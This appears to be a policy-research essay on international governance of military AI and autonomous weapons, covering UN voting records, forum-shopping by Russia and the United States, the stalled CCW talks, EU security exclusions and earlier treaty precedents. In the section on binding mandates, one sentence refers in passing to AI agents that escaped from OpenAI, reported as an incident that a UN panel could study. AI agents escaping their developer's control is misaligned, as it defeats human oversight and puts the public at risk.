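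Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records that the Assembly adopted the first text by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, after Russia, Iran and Israel requested votes on it. A year later, the United States joined those three countries in requesting votes, and five states voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

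The two resolutions were similar, but the 2024 one asked the Secretary-General for a report and the 2025 one called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The American delegation did not cite this difference, though an administration could reasonably have accepted the report and rejected the talks. In its *Explanation of vote*, the delegation warned that the 2025 resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" to control a critical technology and American forces. It called any UN attempt to shape AI's future "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and a threat to innovation. It added that the American military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons.

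It objected to the UN having any authority over AI, so no change to the committee's mandate would have satisfied it. It did not argue that the subject lay outside the committee's field or that another UN body was better placed to deal with it.

In the same statement, the delegation said it was pleased to join the consensus on the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum for cyber security, provided costs stayed down. The United States was willing to accept a UN body on a technology with obvious military uses, in the same committee and on the same day. Familiarity may explain the difference, since the UN had discussed cyber security for more than twenty years. The Mechanism's consensus rule may also explain it, because it lets the United States block any decision it opposes.

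The change in American voting went well beyond AI. Among the texts the committee adopted without a vote in 2024 were five on an arms race in outer space, disarmament and development, environmental norms in arms control, security cooperation in Central Africa, and the work of the Disarmament Commission. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote on all five. Four of them received a single vote against, almost certainly the American one. In its *Explanation of vote* on regional disarmament, the United States also rejected wording about gender, the UN's development goals or the Pact for the Future in sixteen resolutions.

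None of those texts came from a body with a new mandate, so the change of government is an even more likely cause. The AI vote is also weaker evidence of the delegation's position on AI, because a delegation that opposed so many routine UN texts might have opposed this one whatever its subject.

American governments have changed their position on whether the UN should discuss military AI, but the change of president mattered less for binding rules. In December 2021, under Biden, the American delegation to the GGE proposed a non-binding code of conduct when other states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, under Trump, it again preferred voluntary norms.

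The American change of vote did not stop the resolution. The Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that the UN adopted the joint Dutch and Korean text again in 2026. In a body that works by consensus, one government's change of mind could have ended the process. The committee's mandate therefore mattered through its decision rule, while the mandate's subject matter had no visible effect on how the United States voted.

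### What governments do in the forum they prefer

Russia's objections vary with the forum. It told the Security Council that the Council was unrepresentative and lacked expertise. In explaining its vote against the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia (2024) called the CCW "the only optimal" platform and accused the sponsors of undermining the GGE. In its position paper for the June talks in Geneva, Russia (2026) argued that a new agenda item would aggravate the stalemate in the Conference on Disarmament, that a new working group would cost money during the UN's cash crisis, and that summits such as REAIM exclude too many countries.

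Each objection has some merit, but together they leave few forums where a majority could adopt anything. The paper recommends the Disarmament Commission and the GGE, which both work by consensus. It also calls talks on restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, and that agreement would take consensus too. In 2024 Russia had gone further, asserting that international law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons. If that is right, no forum needs to write new rules, and the choice of forum hardly matters.

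Russia also wants future talks to draw only on documents that every state supports. It lists the Pact for the Future and three Assembly resolutions as unsuitable because some countries, including Russia, voted against them or distanced themselves from them. Russia is thus using a vote it lost in New York as a reason to keep the text out of the discussion in Geneva.

The table compares Russia with other governments that have argued for a different forum, or voted against one while praising another.

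| Government | Where it objected | Where it wanted the matter | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Assembly, on autonomous weapons | GGE | Opposed new restrictions and refused to "negotiate" |
| Russia | Security Council, on AI-assisted cyberattacks | Global Mechanism | Called for talks on binding cyber agreements |
| United States | Assembly, on autonomous weapons | GGE | Preferred voluntary norms to a treaty |
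| United States | Assembly, on military AI | Talks outside the UN | Did not endorse the REAIM principles; agreed on an AI incident channel with China |
| EU governments | Second Committee, on Russia's AI draft | Review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 | Not yet known |
| Brazil | Security Council, on AI in general | General Assembly | Joined the consensus that created the Panel and the Dialogue |
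| South Africa | Forums outside the CCW, on autonomous weapons | CCW | Called for negotiations |
| India | Parallel processes on autonomous weapons | CCW | Worked on the text but warned against stigmatising the technology |

Governments that want a treaty and governments that want to prevent one make the same complaint, so the complaint alone is poor evidence of motive. South Africa clearly did not use it to avoid rules. India's motive is less clear. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution, but two years later it voted for another and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. In its explanation of that later vote, India (2025) still called the CCW the appropriate forum.

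The American record on autonomous weapons is close to the Russian one. In the committee's 2025 debate the United States called the GGE "the best forum for multilateral work" on them, then opposed a treaty there. The offer to discuss military AI in general outside the UN had substance, since such talks produced the channel with China. Washington also uses the argument on subjects unrelated to AI. In November 2026 it told the Second Committee that trade discussions belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization, according to EconoTimes. The United States had itself blocked appointments to that organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

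European governments also use mandates as reasons. Britain and France had already promised human control over decisions on nuclear weapons when they voted against the UN General Assembly's demand for it, probably in part because the demand came from the Assembly.

The governments that kept national security out of the AI Act argued that the EU treaty reserved the subject to them. That treaty does not limit the Council of Europe, where they could have accepted AI duties for their security services. But the Council of Europe convention they helped write also lets each party exempt those services. The published drafts do not show which governments wanted this, and any government can still decline the exemption when it ratifies the convention.

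Wanting a veto does not fully explain Russia's conduct, because Russia has one in the Security Council and still wants AI kept out of the Council. One possible reason is publicity. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, while a delegate in Geneva can object to a word in a closed meeting and leave no official record. Russia evidently does not oppose rules as such, since it wants binding agreements on cyber security.

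### Where the wording did bind

Some cases support the view that mandates decide the outcome. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons, although the World Health Assembly had adopted the question by the required majority. The UN's scientific panel could study the agents that escaped from OpenAI, but it could not have studied the same escape from a military laboratory. The EU's AI Office has uncertain grounds for fining a company over a model that never reached the market, even if its officials think the model is dangerous.

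In all of these cases, the mandate limited people who had not written it. Scientists on a panel and officials in an agency cannot widen their own authority, but governments can widen it if enough of them agree. A mandate therefore constrains the Panel's 40 members much more tightly than the Assembly that appointed them. It still affects governments, because they have no independent scientific body on military AI and so receive less of the evidence that might change their minds about it.

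The CCW's consensus rule is harder to classify. Løvold reports that a clear majority at the November 2026 conference initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative wording was in square brackets. Supporters then retreated, first to a "framework protocol", a term nobody could clearly explain, and then to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, Russia rejected even a draft that no longer committed anyone to a treaty. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

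Here a majority wanted action and could not get it, which comes close to supporting the view that the mandate's text decides the outcome. But the consensus rule stopped them only because Russia and the United States used it. Under the same practice of consensus, the parties had banned blinding lasers in 1995. The majority also had ways around the rule, including a treaty outside the CCW, but many of its members hesitated because they wanted the major military powers to take part. The rule turned the preference of a few governments into the result for all 128 parties, whereas in the Assembly the same governments held the same preference and lost the vote.

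### How a mandate changes what governments want

These comparisons treat each government's interests as fixed. But a mandate can change those interests over a decade or more, because it determines who works on a subject and what funding they have.

Expertise is the clearest example. More than twice as many states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons as on military AI in general. Talks under the CCW had given foreign ministries ten years to train a specialist and settle a position on autonomous weapons. No forum had done this for military AI in general, and governments without a position seldom ask for rules. The sponsors of the 2026 exchange then chose Geneva partly because the specialists on autonomous weapons were already there, so one mandate affected where the next discussion took place and who came to it.

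Staff and budgets have similar effects. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors regularly give member states findings to discuss, which the Biological Weapons Convention's few staff cannot do. Existing bodies are also easier to use. When Vorontsov recommended the Disarmament Commission for military AI, he argued in part that states had long ago agreed on its working methods and need not approve them again. This argument from habit would favour an old body over a better-designed new one even if Russia had no interest in the result.

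Long negotiations can also bring governments closer together. After more than ten years of talks under the CCW, the United States and Russia accepted a common description of a lethal autonomous weapon, though neither had an obvious reason to concede it.

The American votes cannot rule out this slower influence, because they compare only two autumns and the influence would work over decades. But it is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what governments would have wanted under another mandate. If governments had left autonomous weapons with the Human Rights Council in 2013, human rights lawyers would probably have led the talks, and policing would have been part of the subject from the start. It is much less likely that Russia or the United States would have been more willing to limit its weapons.

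### How the predictions fared

Drezner's argument has the strongest support. On autonomous weapons, Russia has consistently favoured a forum where it can block decisions and has changed its objections to suit each of the other forums. The United States has done the same since 2025. Under Biden, it voted for two General Assembly resolutions on these weapons, which counts against the argument, although neither resolution asked it to accept a rule. The argument also fits China less well, because China asks for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and has not campaigned against the Assembly's work on military AI as Russia and the United States have.

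The evidence for path dependence is good inside the UN and moderate elsewhere. American, Chinese and Russian texts all kept the limit to civilian AI, with no recorded argument about whether to do so. But negotiators strengthened it twice in six weeks once it was going to restrict a real body. EU governments repeatedly rewrote their exclusion, and the drafters of the Council of Europe's convention dropped the defence exclusion from one version before restoring it. Governments seem to copy a limit until it starts to matter to them, then renegotiate it. The UN's limit may also change, because Russia suggested in June 2026 that states discuss how to distinguish civil from military AI.

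Helfer's account of regime shifting has weak support so far. Supporters of a treaty completed his first stage by winning large majorities in the Assembly, but they have not clearly used wording from those resolutions to overcome opposition in the CCW. Pressure from the Assembly might have contributed to the move from formulating "elements" to elaborating an instrument, though the approaching end of the GGE's mandate would have forced some decision anyway. It may also be too early to judge, since the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons only in December 2023, and developing countries needed about seven years to get from the TRIPS agreement to the Doha Declaration on medicines.

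Gehring and Faude's division of labour exists mainly on paper. When states excluded military AI from the Panel and the Dialogue, they could point to the First Committee, which took up the subject. But the Geneva exchange could only discuss it, and no one gave military AI an equivalent of the Panel. The research on non-decisions fits the record better, with one important exception. Nobody in the EU seriously tried to bring purely military AI into the AI Act, but Parliament and campaigners fought openly over national security and lost. The UN case falls in between, because states added the exclusion during private negotiations, but Global Partners Digital objected to it while the drafts were still changing.

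These conclusions rest on a few cases that are not independent. Most involve the same governments, often represented by the same diplomats, and nearly all the evidence dates from 2023 to 2026, when relations between the major powers were unusually bad. Every case also involves a gap in governance, and studying only failures has the same weakness that Dimitrov and colleagues found in studying only successful agreements.

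Above all, the cleanest comparison depends on a single change of government. The GGE has to recommend the legal form of its instrument by the end of 2028, a few weeks after the American presidential election. If the group needs more time, a new administration could face the same forum and the same consensus rule in January 2029, which would allow a second comparison.

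## How have such boundaries been moved before?

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons can pursue them without waiting for another American administration. Since the 1990s, when a forum could not act, states have negotiated outside it, used a majority vote in the UN General Assembly to open talks, or persuaded the members of an existing body to broaden what it covers. All three routes have produced binding law, but they differ in which governments accepted it and how much it affected those that didn't.

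### Leaving the forum

The CCW had a protocol on landmines from the start. At its first review conference, in 1995 and 1996, the parties only tightened it, although the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General wanted a total ban. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines.

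They met the deadline, partly because of how they chose the participants. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons, explains that only states that had signed a declaration committing them to a ban could take full part in the final talks, while others could observe. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, though nobody called one. The United States took part and asked for a geographic exception to keep mines in Korea, but the other negotiators refused. They adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and more than 120 states signed it that December.

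Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. On the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, which had failed to agree on negotiations, Norway announced a separate process. Forty-six states endorsed the goal of a ban in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Norway and a few allies wrote the drafts themselves and avoided the square brackets that would fill the CCW's text in November 2026.

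Both treaties led their members to destroy weapons. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. By 2022, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks. China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

The United States offers the best evidence that a treaty can influence a state that stays out. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more humanitarian mine clearance than any other country. The treaty may have helped successive presidents keep to this restraint, but it cannot have started it. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the American transfer of mines to Ukraine in 2024 broke a 32-year moratorium on exports, so the moratorium began about five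 years before the treaty. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the remaining geographic limits on American use of the mines.

Russia and Myanmar, also outside the treaty, have continued to use mines on a large scale. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which was a party to the treaty.

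The cluster munitions treaty had a clearer effect on the CCW itself. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, sought a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About fifty states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, objected. The consensus rule that had earlier led them to negotiate outside the CCW allowed them to block the weaker protocol.

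### The landmine treaty loses its eastern members

A weapons ban is hardest to keep for states that border a likely enemy outside the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states left in December, Finland in January 2026 and, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

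Ukraine could not leave the treaty while at war, because a warring state's withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to stay engaged.

The treaty still had 162 parties in June 2026 despite these exits, according to The Diplomatic Insight (2026). But most members do not border a hostile power with a large army, and five that do gave up the ban once they felt threatened. Norway, which also borders Russia, has kept the ban, but the exits are still a serious warning for anyone planning a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia would not join.

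### Using the Assembly's majority

The effort to ban nuclear weapons took a different route because governments without them wanted the UN to convene the talks. The Conference on Disarmament was deadlocked, and in 2015 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final declaration. Norway, Mexico and Austria had meanwhile hosted three conferences on what a nuclear explosion does to people and the environment, and 127 states had signed a pledge to work for a legal ban.

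In December 2015, 138 states in the Assembly voted to set up a working group. The following summer, the group recommended negotiations. The First Committee agreed to them in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the Assembly confirmed the mandate that December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. Negotiators met in New York for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July.

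On 7 July 2017, states at a conference convened by the UN General Assembly adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against. Under a consensus rule, that single vote would have stopped the treaty. The Assembly route gave campaigners less access than they had in the landmine and cluster munitions talks, where they sat in the room. This time, negotiators shut them out of the closed meetings on the final text.

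The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states joined the talks or the treaty. On the day it was adopted, Britain, France and the United States declared that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Its supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons over decades, as they believe the earlier treaties did with mines. So far the nuclear-armed states show little sign of feeling that stigma. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that these states have continued to resist disarmament and are spending more on their arsenals.

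### Widening a mandate from inside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of members widening an existing mandate. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal.

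China, India and Brazil objected that the ozone treaty had no authority over HFCs because these gases do not harm ozone. They argued that HFCs belonged under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement that already listed them and required no cuts from developing countries. For several years they kept the parties from opening formal negotiations. Supporters answered that the ozone treaty had created the market for HFCs and that its parties should deal with the consequences.

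The terms on offer changed while the legal argument stayed the same. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in June 2013 to use the Montreal Protocol against HFCs, and India proposed its own amendment in 2015. Late that year the parties agreed to negotiate, and on 15 October 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment by consensus. China and most developing countries did not have to freeze their use of HFCs until 2024, and India and several others not until 2028. Richer countries promised more money through the Montreal Protocol's fund. A savings clause also keeps HFCs within the climate convention, which addressed the objection about the proper forum without deciding which treaty that was.

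More than 160 states have ratified the amendment, including China, India, Russia and the United States. From 2033 its parties may not trade HFCs with countries outside it, so a state that stays out loses customers. American manufacturers wanted to keep their customers and lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Governments have no similar commercial incentive to join the three weapons treaties.

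| Agreement | Route | Time to adoption | Parties | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Outside the UN | Under a year from the Ottawa meeting | 162 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Outside the UN | 15 months from the Oslo meeting | About 110 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Assembly mandate | Under seven months from the mandate | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
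| HFCs, 2016 | Amendment to an existing treaty | Seven years from the first proposal | More than 160 | None |

The four cases suggest a trade-off between speed and reach. Negotiators who excluded opponents finished quickly, while those who had to win over China and India needed seven years. Because the cases were chosen for their success, they cannot show how often each route fails.

### Autonomous weapons through the Assembly

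Campaigners support an Assembly mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but no government has tabled one so far. Human Rights Watch (2025) calls the Assembly a more inclusive forum than the CCW. Other supporters of a treaty are less committed to that forum. Stop Killer Robots considers the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations. The ICRC (2026) asked for a First Committee resolution on the urgency of negotiations, not for a separate set of talks.

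A mandate appears to have enough votes. It would need a simple majority in the First Committee and at most two thirds of those voting in the Assembly. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved its latest text on these weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

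That resolution, however, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", so a state could vote for it and still want no other forum. States that oppose talks outside the CCW have already had some influence in New York. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* attributes the two-day limit on the 2025 consultations to their concerted push. An actual mandate to negotiate would force American allies in Europe and Asia to choose between the treaty and Washington, as the 2016 nuclear vote did, when most NATO members voted no.

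Some governments also worried in 2022 that starting a process elsewhere would look like bad faith while the CCW was still at work. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the CCW's own 2019 guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, not the only one. The worry is stronger now that the GGE has a task until the end of 2028. But Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and the parties then failed to adopt one.

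Austria, Ireland and Mexico could lead such a process. They belonged to the core groups behind the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear treaties, and they were among the seven states that proposed, before the November conference, to negotiate a CCW protocol in 25 days during 2027. With few changes, the seven states' draft could serve as the starting point for an Assembly resolution.

The hardest objection is that the treaty would leave out the armies most likely to use these weapons, and the precedents are mixed on how much that matters. Like landmines, many autonomous weapons are cheap, and dozens of states could buy them, so a ban among buyers would remove a large part of the market. But the major powers see autonomy as central to their future forces, much as they see nuclear weapons, and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that several of Russia's neighbours might not stay bound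 for long, if they joined at all. A treaty that regulated most of these weapons and banned only those that nobody can control would require less of these states than the landmine ban did.

### A wider remit for the Scientific Panel

No government is on record as proposing that the UN's Scientific Panel study military AI, though Global Partners Digital objected to the exclusion of the subject during the drafting. The General Assembly could lift the limit by amending resolution 79/325, which takes only a majority vote, and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact would be an obvious time to do it. States appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition, which showed that they will vote when consensus fails.

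Opponents could reply that changing the wording by vote would lose the Panel the cooperation it depends on. The Panel needs experts from the countries where most AI research takes place, and it has to persuade governments that did not choose its members. If China and Russia joined the United States in rejecting it, its findings on civilian AI would lose influence too, and armies would still keep their evidence secret.

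The ozone case suggests how sponsors might justify having the Panel cover military uses of AI. They could argue that its remit already includes general-purpose models, and therefore published research on the effects of their use by armies. They could also add a clause stating that the Panel's work does not affect the mandates of the GGE and the First Committee, and limit the Panel to public sources. They would have less to bargain with than the ozone negotiators, who could offer money and later deadlines, but a scientific report would not require any government to give anything up.

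### Narrower security exclusions

In April 2024, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed narrowing the security exclusion in the AI convention. It was the most fully drafted proposal to narrow such an exclusion, but the ministers did not adopt it. Amending the convention now would require every party's acceptance, although a government can decline the national security exemption on its own.

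The European Parliament, in its 2023 position, and digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights favoured an AI Act without the national security exclusion. To remove the exclusion now, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to Article 2(3), and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, at least 15 of the 27 with 65 percent of the population, would have to approve it. France and the eight governments that backed France in the closed meetings of 2022 and 2023 represent roughly 43 percent of the EU's population. If they or their successors still wanted the exclusion, they could block the amendment by themselves.

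Those governments also object that an amendment covering an intelligence service's own operations might fail in court. Only a treaty change, which every member state must ratify, would solve that problem. An amendment limited to private companies would be easier to defend after the Court of Justice's 2020 judgments, and its wording could come from the savings clause in Spain's October 2023 note.
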